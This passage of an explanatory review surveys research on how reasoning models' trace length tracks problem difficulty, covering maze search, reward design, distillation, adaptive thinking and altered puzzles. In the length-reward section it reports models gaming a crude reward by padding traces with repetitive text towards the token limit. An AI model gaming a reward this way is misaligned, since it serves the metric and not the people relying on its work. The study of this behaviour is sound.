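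Palod and colleagues then tested the model on other kinds of maze. The training mazes had no loops, so only one route connected any two cells. Two of the new kinds also had no loops but had a different pattern of corridors and dead ends. Two others had loops. One consisted of caves carved out by a random walk, and the other, named after an earlier project called Searchformer, had walls scattered over 30% to 50% of the grid. Across all these mazes, trace length followed the true search length only loosely, and on the Searchformer mazes the link disappeared.

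A separate test used grids with no obstacles between start and goal. The model produced a valid path for only 5 of 100, and some traces reached the 32,000-token limit.

The traces that reached the limit must have consisted mostly of repeated or impossible steps, because a valid search could not have been that long. The open area was 22 by 22 cells (484 in total), and on an open grid A* adds each cell to its list at most once and visits it at most once. Even a search of every cell would take at most 968 entries, or about 4,800 tokens.

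### Why an empty grid might be hard

An empty grid is trivial for a person, but searching it requires a check that the training mazes never did. Those mazes had no loops, so a search could reach each cell from only one side, and the model could learn to add every open neighbour to its list except the cell it had just come from. In an open space, the search keeps meeting cells that are already on the list, and A* has to leave them out. A model that had learned the simpler rule would add the same cells again and again, and might never stop.

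Palod and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the pattern of failures. They say the correlation vanished on the Searchformer mazes and the caves, which are the two kinds with loops. If the explanation is right, these problems were new to the model in substance as well as in appearance, because they needed a check it had never practised.

Palod and colleagues conclude instead that trace length depends on how far a problem lies from the training data, not on how much computation it needs. Their results support the claim about computation much better than the claim about distance. Suppose three familiar mazes require searches of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the model writes 1,100, 1,900 and 3,000. For three unfamiliar mazes that require the same searches, it writes 2,600, 900 and 2,500. Trace length no longer follows search length, but the average trace is 2,000 tokens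 for both sets, so the model doesn't write more for the unfamiliar mazes.

Palod and colleagues don't show that length depends on distance, because they neither measure distance nor provide evidence that length changes with it. They compare scatter plots without giving correlation coefficients, and their results don't distinguish a gradual effect of distance from a simple difference between mazes with and without loops. The Searchformer method also throws out mazes that are too easy, which narrows the range of search lengths and tends to weaken any correlation.

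The model's trace lengths on the empty grids are also hard to interpret because it nearly always failed there, and a model that can't carry out the search can't write a trace of the right length. It produced only five valid paths, too few to show whether its successful traces had sensible lengths.

Unlike most reasoning models, the maze model was also trained only to imitate A* traces. It never got a reward for finding a path, and nothing in its training favored shorter traces. Palod and colleagues extend their warning to R1, arguing that rewards for correct answers don't grade the intermediate text either. But unlike pure imitation, those rewards make a trace more likely if it leads to the right answer.

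Hu and Wang link the maze experiment to the objection that traces are only scaffolding for the answer, and they answer it with their arithmetic results. The two findings are compatible, because the arithmetic problems were ordinary sums and the maze model's traces also followed complexity on mazes like those it was trained on.

### What rewards alone can teach

Rewards for correct answers can produce traces of the right length, at least in a simple case. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) gave a model the links of two separate chains, in any order, and asked it to name the last point of the chain containing a given starting point. The model writes one point at a time and stops when it names the end of either chain. It earns 1 for the correct end and 0 for the other, however many points it wrote.

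Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training leads a very simple model to move straight to the end of the right chain, even though it could earn nearly the full reward by wandering back and forth until it reached the end by chance.

The reason is that wandering gives the model more chances to make a long jump, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. If *h* is the chance of at least one such jump, and the model otherwise stays on the right chain, its accuracy is

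(1 − *h*) + *h*/2 = 1 − *h*/2.

Suppose each step has a 2% chance of a jump. A five-step walk then ends correctly 95% of the time, and a 50-step walk 68% of the time. Direct walks therefore earn more reward, even though length isn't penalized. After 500 steps the chance of ending correctly is close to 50%, so the reward gives almost no information about which steps were good. The paper also proves that training makes no progress in any practical amount of time if every example starts far from the end, for roughly this reason, so the training data must include some easy examples.

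Once the model has learned to follow the chain directly to its end, its trace is as long as the remaining chain, even from starting points it never trained on. It doesn't have to estimate the length beforehand.

Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar need for easy examples in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to solve systems of linked equations. When trained only on problems of complexity 15, the model solved 53% of new problems at that level, compared with 96% when trained on a mixture from 1 to 15. Training on a mixture from 1 to 10 still gave 92%, although none of those training problems were as complex as the test problems. These results concern accuracy, not trace length. Because the longer problems needed the same method as the shorter ones, the results show that a model can extend a practised method to more steps, not that it can find a new one.

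Even a practised method can fail when it has to run for longer. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models to judge whether statements in formal logic were true. Some models wrote out a proof before answering and others answered immediately. The training statements had proofs up to the median length, and the test statements had longer ones.

Writing a proof generally helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short. It hurt on versions of the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole), whose proofs can be enormously long. On these, one model that answered immediately beat its proof-writing counterpart by about 50 percentage points. The models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary errors but often failed to finish, perhaps partly because Tong and colleagues trained them by imitation,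 as Palod and colleagues did with theirs. In both experiments, a very long trace was a sign that the model had lost the ability to stop, so counting it as extra effort on a hard problem would be a mistake.

### Copying a larger model's reasoning

Companies often use imitation to make small reasoning models, a process known as distillation. A large model solves many problems, and a smaller one learns to reproduce its text. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether the smaller models also learn to divide their effort in the same way. (The Chinese phrases come from a story about someone who copies another town's way of walking and forgets their own, and a saying about a student who surpasses the teacher.)

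They used six of the tasks on which de Varda and colleagues had timed people. R1's token counts correlated with human times at 0.64 on average. The average was 0.34 for six smaller models trained on R1's output. Size could explain some of that gap, so a fairer comparison is with ordinary models of the same families and sizes, which averaged 0.53. The distilled models were more accurate than these counterparts (90% against 86%), but their trace lengths correlated less with human thinking times.

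Hu and colleagues think the small models copied how much R1 writes without learning when to write it. They support this with a "linear inflation law", according to which distilled models use about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as their counterparts. That figure compares averages for whole models. A uniform increase in length can't explain the weaker match, because multiplying the length of every trace by the same factor doesn't change the correlation. The distilled models must also have changed how they divided their text among individual problems.

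Some of the drop may be noise, because each model attempted each problem only once. If small distilled models vary more from run to run than ordinary ones, a single run would make their match with people look worse than it is. Hu and colleagues credit reinforcement learning for R1's match, but DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.56. So they have better evidence that copying traces does harm than that rewards are necessary. They did not vary how familiar the problems were.

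In another study, imitation led to traces of nearly constant length. *m2sv* (Shin, Buriek and Molybog, 2026) showed models an overhead map of a road junction and a photograph taken there, and asked which way the camera was pointing. It sorted the examples into easy, medium and hard by how long people spent on them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote more on the harder ones. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on about 4,400 correct traces from an earlier Gemini model, wrote short traces of almost the same length at every level. Further training with rewards didn't change this.

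The model showed little ability to adjust its effort even before the training, when its traces were long and had no consistent trend with difficulty. Its accuracy rose from 34% to 40% after imitation and to 44% after the rewards, compared with 31% for guessing. A model that is still wrong more than half the time may gain little by writing more on the examples that people find hard. Shin and colleagues also tried the trained models on other spatial tests, with mixed results, but analysed trace length only on the street photographs.

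### Paying for length

A developer who wants shorter or longer traces can reward length directly. *To Think or Not to Think* describes what happens when the reward is as crude as possible. With *y* = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *L* for the length of the trace and *L*max for the maximum, the two rewards were

short: *y* − *L*/*L*max

long: *y* + *L*/*L*max.

The long reward has an obvious flaw. A wrong answer of the maximum length earns 1, as much as an immediate correct answer.

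Under this reward, the traces of three Qwen3 models grew quickly towards the limit of 6,144 tokens. For the smallest and the largest, the share of responses that reached a final answer fell to about 35–40%. Accuracy among the finished answers barely changed. The longer traces contained more sentences with phrases typical of going in circles, so much of the extra text was probably repetition.

The reward for short responses worked at first, but average length later began to rise again in the 4-billion-parameter model. Correct answers were still getting shorter, but wrong ones were getting longer, and fewer responses ended in a readable answer. The paper suggests that the pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. The smallest model's traces collapsed to a very short length and its accuracy fell, while the largest model stayed fairly stable.

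The paper's own method, CARE, chooses between the two rewards for each question. The model makes 16 attempts, and CARE compares the accuracy of the eight shortest and the eight longest. If the short attempts are more accurate, for example with six right against three, the question gets the short reward. If the long attempts are more accurate, it gets the long reward. If the two halves are equally accurate, length doesn't count.

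This is close to estimating the value of computation from experience, although the same selection effect as in chess can make extra thinking look harmful. Across four sets of mathematics questions, the method still raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.7% to 57.4% and cut its average trace from about 11,100 tokens to 6,900. Ordinary training with GRPO accounted for much of this improvement, reaching 54.8% with 7,800 tokens.

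When someone later uses the model, it gets one attempt and can't compare long answers with short ones, so it has to rely on what it learned from similar questions. The test questions included competition papers from 2026, but the training and the tests were all mathematics, so the results don't show whether the model would use its tokens well in another subject.

Zhang and colleagues did find some transfer to another subject. To make models more additive, they paired unrelated questions and had a larger model answer each question alone and both together, eight times each. From the correct answers, they picked one trace for each question and one for the pair, choosing the three so that the pair's trace was as close as possible in length to the other two combined. They then trained smaller models on these traces. In the smallest model, the additivity error fell from 0.53 to 0.31, still well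 short of additive. Its average accuracy on mathematics tests rose by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.7 after training on correct traces picked at random, so the choice of lengths mattered.

The training questions were all mathematics, but the same model also improved on code. The rank correlation between the length of its traces and the number of steps in the code questions rose from 0.15 before training to 0.91 afterwards. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that a trained change in length can carry over to different material. However, the model may simply have stopped skipping its reasoning and begun to work through every repetition. Copying a stronger model's traces might have produced some of this change regardless of their lengths.

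### Choosing whether to think at all

Another approach is to let the model decide whether to write a trace. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata and colleagues, 2024) built the value of computation into a training reward that penalized unnecessary reasoning. Newer methods give the model an explicit choice. In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the model begins every response with a marker that means either "think" or "don't think".

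The model first learns to answer both with and without thinking, from about 600,000 mathematics solutions of each kind. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers. GRPO scores each attempt against the group's average, so a larger reward for short answers lowers the scores of long ones. If four short correct answers earn 1.5 each and four long correct ones earn 1, the average is 1.25, and training discourages the long answers even though they are right. Xu and colleagues instead leave the scores of correct long answers unchanged and add a small bonus to correct short ones. The model learns to skip thinking where that works and to think where skipping leads to mistakes, because the thinking attempts then score higher. Thousands of later tokens can outweigh the single marker that determines whether the model thinks, so Xu and colleagues also give that marker ten times the usual weight.

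A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way skipped its reasoning on 78% of a set of fairly easy mathematics questions and on 10% to 13% of competition questions. It was slightly more accurate than a model that always reasoned, and used about 44% fewer tokens.

Xu and colleagues also tested the method on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using a model they had trained only on mathematics. The model answered 50.4% of the questions correctly and skipped its reasoning on 31.3%. A model that always reasoned got 47.5% right, and one that never did got 35.3%.

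Some arithmetic helps to show whether it chose well. If it had skipped questions at random, and matched each of those models in its own mode, it would have scored

0.313 × 35.3% + 0.687 × 47.5% = 43.7%.

It did almost seven points better. Before the reward training, the model skipped thinking on 44.1% of the questions and scored 41.8%, close to the 42.1% that random skipping would give. So the rewards may have taught it to choose when to think in a way that works outside mathematics. But they may also just have improved its answers, both with and without thinking. Even perfect choices about when to think wouldn't explain a score above that of the model that always thought, unless thinking sometimes made answers worse. Overall scores can't separate these explanations, which would take a record of which questions the model skipped thinking on and how it would have done on them if it had thought.

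Science questions were further from the model's mathematics training than competition problems were, yet it skipped thinking on them at least about two and a half times as often. A model that treated an unfamiliar subject as a reason to think would have skipped thinking less often on the science questions. Thinking was useful on those questions, where always thinking scored 12 points higher than never thinking. However, the underlying Qwen model had read a great deal of other text before any of this training, presumably including science, so the questions may have been less unfamiliar to it than the mathematics training alone would suggest.

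## Altered problems: familiar wording, changed task

Few people outside AI companies know what the largest models were trained on, but the training data almost certainly included the famous puzzles and their solutions many times. Researchers can therefore test a model by editing a famous puzzle. Some edits change how the problem looks but keep the method for solving it, and others do the reverse. In both cases, the expected thinking time depends on whether thinking time tracks the problem's appearance or its true novelty.

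Most studies of altered problems record only whether the answers were right. If a model gives the memorized answer to the original problem, that can show that it recognized the wording, but not how long it thought before answering.

### A simple question made to look hard

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, hid very simple counting questions, whose answer is always 2, among irrelevant mathematics. Each question mentions two things, such as an apple and an orange, then makes one to five statements about probabilities and the like, and asks how many fruits you have.

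A question of this kind might add that the apple has a 37% chance of being a Braeburn. The apple is one fruit whatever its variety, so there are still two fruits. Someone who assumed that every number in a question mattered could answer 0.37 + 1 = 1.37 fruits.

Models answered almost perfectly when they wrote little or no reasoning. As the number of irrelevant statements rose, their traces got longer and their accuracy fell, although counting to two was no harder. The models tended to start with the irrelevant details, consider the simple answer, and then return to the details. This looks like a response to surface difficulty, but a model that commented on every statement would also write more as statements were added, without treating the question as hard.

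Gema and colleagues tested in two ways whether longer reasoning lowered accuracy. In one test, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. In the other, they let the models decide how long to reason, collected five responses to each question and ranked them by length. When the questions included five irrelevant statements, R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest.

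R1's accuracy showed no such fall when the researchers set the amount of reasoning, so its long responses may have been long because the reasoning had already gone wrong. Claude's accuracy fell in both tests, which is better evidence that extra thinking can reduce accuracy. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier, but o3 also wrote less. Gema and colleagues designed these questions to trick models. Longer reasoning didn't lower accuracy on ordinary school mathematics, including one set of questions with irrelevant details.

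They also wrote trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes. In the birthday paradox, a room needs only 23 people for a better-than-even chance that two share a birthday, because

1 − (364/365 × 363/365 × … × 343/365) = 0.507.

The trivial version states that there is a 50.7% chance that at least two of the *n* people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are, so the answer is one. Models often began by comparing the problem to the birthday paradox and then tried to apply the complicated solution. Google DeepMind put a similar question on a recruitment page to screen out applicants using a language model.

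When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, adding irrelevant mathematics to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3. Gema and colleagues suggest that the additions made the paradox harder to recognize, so the models read the actual question. If models responded only to how hard a question looks, the extra mathematics should have lowered accuracy here too, so recognizing a particular problem must have a separate effect. The evidence is imperfect because the question sets can't have matched exactly. There were 92 questions without added mathematics and 180 at each other level. The experiment also left out the genuine paradoxes, so it can't show whether a model writes more or less when the familiar solution is the right one.

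### One decisive change

In one riddle from *The Riddle Riddle*, a cowboy arrives on Friday, spends three days in town and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and there is no trick. Nine models averaged 84.9% on genuine riddles and 50.7% on altered ones, while 100 people averaged 50.5% and 80.5%.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and to fail the altered version.

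All the models ran without extended reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether they would have slowed down. The only hint is that the researchers had to turn reasoning off for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 because its responses kept exceeding the hosting service's time limit, which suggests it was writing a great deal about some very short questions.

The comparison with people is also less direct because the researchers discarded answers from people who already knew a riddle. The remaining people had no remembered answer to repeat, while the models often did. Luchins's water-jar experiments suggest that people who had practised the original riddles would make more mistakes on the altered versions. People had unlimited time, and the study doesn't report times for individual riddles.

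Models that write reasoning traces do better on altered puzzles than ordinary models do, but they still solve fewer of them than of the originals. On the 97 famous puzzles that Malek and colleagues collected, o3 solved 88% of the originals and 74% of the easy altered versions. R1 solved 88% and 60%, and GPT-4o, an ordinary model, solved 75% and 20%. The models also differ in other ways, so the reasoning traces may not explain the whole gap between them.

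A model can reach a correct answer while still relying on a method remembered from the original problem. Given 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, o1 considered the remainder when *P* + 2*Y* is divided by 3, where *P* and *Y* are the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons. Meetings don't change this remainder. It starts at 0 and would also be 0 if every chameleon were maroon, so o1 answered yes. But this shows only that the original proof of impossibility no longer applies. o1 never gave the simple proof, which is to pair each purple chameleon with a yellow one. Malek and colleagues found material from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, but they measured only correctness and types of error, so their results can't show whether o1 spent longer on the altered problems than on the originals.

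Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found much the same with 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but much worse on the variants, on which people did better than the models. The models also gave needlessly elaborate answers. The researchers analysed 50 responses step by step, but all were to variants, so the analysis can't show whether a model writes more for a variant than for the original.

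The same mistake occurs with probability puzzles. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door then wins two times in three. If the host instead opens a door at random and happens to miss the prize, switching wins only half the time. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that several models gave the usual advice to switch in an altered problem where that advice was wrong. This result also concerns accuracy, not thinking time.

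*MATH-Perturb* (2025) comes close to an ideal design. It uses two edited versions of each competition problem, one that the original method still solves and one that needs harder techniques. If a model wrote more only for the harder versions, that would be good evidence that it responds to more than wording. But the paper compares only whether the answers were right, not how much the models wrote. In under 10% of cases, a model failed both the original and the simple edit but solved the harder one, which the paper attributes to people misjudging what a model will find difficult.

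### Habits picked up during a conversation

A model can also become fixed on a method it has just used. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrapBench*, tested this with a version of the game in which players combine four numbers to make 24. The earlier games needed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A later game, with the numbers 4, 1, 1 and 1, needed a factorial (4! × 1 × 1 × 1 = 24). Google's Gemini 3 Flash found this solution when it saw the problem alone, but kept trying basic arithmetic when it had the earlier games in its memory.

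For the numbers 0, 2, 2 and 8, the solution is 8 × (2 + 2 − 0!) = 24, since 0! is 1. With the earlier games in memory, the model instead produced 8 × (2 + 2) − 0 and gave the result as 24, when it is 32.

This closely resembles the water-jar experiment. On the group of tests that includes this game, Gemini's score fell from 71 to 44 out of 100 when it could read the whole previous conversation. A long conversation alone doesn't seem to be the cause. In related tests that required Gemini to stop following a rule from an earlier task, it scored 92 with no history, 94 with a harmless history and 31 with a misleading one.

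The scores combine correctness with format, relevance and efficiency, so they can't show whether the model thought for longer. A model that kept trying basic arithmetic might write a long trace without considering anything new, like the chess experts who found the smothered mate.

### A known method in unfamiliar dress

Disguising a problem can make it easier or harder, depending on whether the remembered solution still works. On 64 of Malek and colleagues' puzzles, R1 solved 80% of the originals, 67% of the easy versions, and 73% of the easy versions moved to a new setting, such as the one with football fans. The new setting helped because it hid the original puzzle, whose remembered solution was wrong for the easy version. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* describes the opposite effect. Many models did worse when a classic paradox was reworded but kept its structure,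 because they no longer recognized a problem whose solution they knew, though some stronger models still recognized it.

These accuracy results don't show whether changing a problem's appearance makes a model write more, but *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) gives token counts. The model receives a mathematics problem with scrambled text and instructions for unscrambling it, and has to restore the problem before solving it. On a transformation called Rectangle Perimeter, Nvidia's Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens and got nothing right. On another, Snake (Vertical), a Qwen model averaged 13,000 tokens and was right 1% of the time.

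Restoring the text adds steps, so the scrambled problem is more complex as well as less familiar. But the added steps can't account for most of this length. A 60-word problem has about 350 characters, and copying them out one at a time would take well under 1,000 tokens. The paper describes the models as stuck in unproductive loops, like the small maze model when given an empty grid. Since almost every attempt failed, these counts show what happens when a model can't get started, not how much longer it takes to solve a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form.

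Invented names cause a different measurement problem. Malek and colleagues asked models to pick the correct negation of a logical formula whose parts were named with single letters, words about films, or random 20-character strings. They conclude that models always did best with letters and worst with random strings, but their figures include exceptions. On the most complex formulas, o1 was right 75% of the time with letters, 80% with film words and 62% with random strings, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82% with both letters and random strings. The study compares only accuracy, and token counts would be hard to interpret anyway because a random string takes several tokens to write each time it appears. Some models shortened the strings to single letters, which would hide part of the effect.

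Translation has the same difficulty. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, gave models the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They cut off each trace at various points and made the model answer immediately. Averaged over these points, the largest model distilled from R1 was right 75% of the time in English and 38% in Swahili. But a low average could mean that the model reached the right answer late or that it never did. Counting tokens wouldn't settle which, because models tend to split words in less common languages into more pieces, so the same reasoning takes more tokens.

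Arithmetic in another number base avoids most of these problems. In base nine, 27 + 46 is 74, because 7 + 6 is thirteen, or one nine and four left over. The problem has the same digits and the same carry as in base ten, so it takes about as many steps and tokens to work through. People would probably slow down, as Logan's participants did when their letters changed, but none of the studies here tests whether reasoning models do.

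### Problems that need a new method

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems that suit one method, then tested it on similar-looking problems that need another. One training question asks how many five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. The model can list the possible numbers of each letter and count the arrangements for each. There are six combinations, which give

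10 + 20 + 10 + 30 + 30 + 30 = 130 words.

In the test version, the task is to count the words of length *n* that can be made from three different letters, each available *n* − 1 times. Here it is easier to count all words and subtract those that use one letter too many times. Without the limit there are 3ⁿ words, and it rules out only the three that repeat a single letter throughout, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3, or 240 for *n* = 5.

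Training raised the model's accuracy on the familiar kinds of problem, but accuracy stayed near zero on most of the new-method problems. On one type, finding the rank of a matrix, the model had done unusually well before training and got worse afterwards. The Qwen model's earlier training had included a lot of mathematics, so it may have seen the new methods before. Still, these problems come closer than most to testing what happens when a problem looks familiar but needs a method the solver hasn't practised.

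The test of new methods reports only accuracy, so it can't show whether the model slowed down. A longer trace wouldn't have shown that the model was looking for a new method. For *n* = 5, listing combinations still works, but there are 18 of them instead of six, so a model that listed them all would also write more.

Sun and colleagues measured R1's traces on problems that grow more complex but can still be solved by the same method. Wrong responses were longer than right ones at every level of complexity, and on some tasks the traces got shorter at the highest levels, as Shojaee and colleagues also found. When R1 got the rank of a matrix wrong, calculation took up about 65% of the trace for the simplest problems and less than 40% for the most complex. Guesses about the answer filled much of the rest. At those shares, an 8,000-token trace on one of the most complex problems would contain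 slightly less calculation than a 5,000-token trace on one of the simplest.

### Questions with a number missing

The clearest token counts for altered problems come from unanswerable questions. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one necessary number from each of 582 school mathematics questions. For example, a question might ask how far James runs each week if he runs three sprints three times a week, without giving their length. The table shows the average response length in tokens and how often the model declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

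| Model | Complete question | Number missing | Declined when number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |

The three reasoning models wrote between 2.4 and 3.9 times as much when a number was missing. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are ordinary language models, wrote slightly less. Extra reading or calculation can't explain the increase, because the altered question is shorter than the original and requires less calculation.

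The reasoning models usually noticed the fault. In 95.5% of its traces, R1 wrote that the question might be unanswerable, on average at the second of about 54 steps. It then kept rereading the question and guessing at what the user had meant, using words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per response, compared with four for complete questions. When asked for the value of *a* with no other information, it generated thousands of tokens before answering 2.

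R1 declined to answer far less often than GPT-4o, which wrote a sixteenth as much, so the extra text doesn't seem to have helped R1 recognize when it couldn't answer. This pattern doesn't hold for all reasoning models, since o1 declined more often than either.

Fan and colleagues suspect that the habit starts in training with rewards that do too little to discourage long responses, and then spreads when smaller models copy the traces. To test how easily it spreads, they trained an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on 50 of R1's responses to unanswerable formulas. The model then wrote longer responses to school questions in general. Its responses were longer still when a number was missing, which hadn't been the case before the training. It also declined less often. So a few examples of one kind of faulty question can teach a model to write at length about another kind.

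People behave differently, and the ones Tsvilodub and colleagues timed spent about as long on incomplete questions as on complete ones. This is the closest to matched timing data for any of these edits, although the people and Fan and colleagues' models answered different questions.

### Remembered questions and fresh ones

A model might write less about a question it has memorized than about a new one of the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues came close to testing this. They took the school problems that their models could answer without a reasoning trace, perhaps from memory or by quick calculation, and changed one number in each so that the old answer should no longer be right.

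The largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of the edited English questions in ten attempts at each when it had no reasoning trace, and to 20% when it could write a new one. The true rate of recitation is probably lower, because about a tenth of the edits mistakenly left the answer unchanged. The researchers also reworded the original questions without changing the numbers. In ten attempts at each, the model found the right answer to 81% of these without a trace and 99% with one.

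The written reasoning seems to help, since it makes the model less likely to recite an outdated answer and better at handling new wording. But the comparison covers only answers, so it can't show whether the model wrote more for an edited question than for a familiar one.

Recalling an answer might not shorten a model's trace. Liu and colleagues also examined Nemotron-32B, which often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its trace and then kept reflecting. Suppose a model recalls the answer to one question in 200 tokens and checks it for 1,500, but works out the answer to a new question in 800 tokens and checks it for 400. The trace for the remembered question would be longer, at 1,700 tokens against 1,200, even though the model reached that answer much sooner.

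### Which combinations have measurements

The table sorts these alterations by how the problem looks and whether the solver has the method. Questions with a missing number have their own row because no method can answer them.

| How it looks | Method | Altered problems | Length of model traces | Human times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Known | Altered riddles, easy versions of famous puzzles, trivial birthday question | No comparison with the originals | None |
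| Unfamiliar | Known | Counting among irrelevant mathematics, scrambled text, renamed symbols | Longer with more irrelevant statements; very long on scrambled text, but almost always wrong | None on these problems |
| Familiar | Not learned | Word-counting and other new-method problems in *OMEGA* | None | None |
| Unfamiliar | Not learned | None | None for large models | None |
| Familiar | None exists | School questions with a number missing | About two to four times as long | About the same as for complete questions |

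Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Malek and colleagues already have two easy versions of each of 64 puzzles. Both versions need the same reasoning, but only one resembles the famous original. Someone would only have to count the tokens a reasoning model writes for each version, and time people who know the originals on the same questions.
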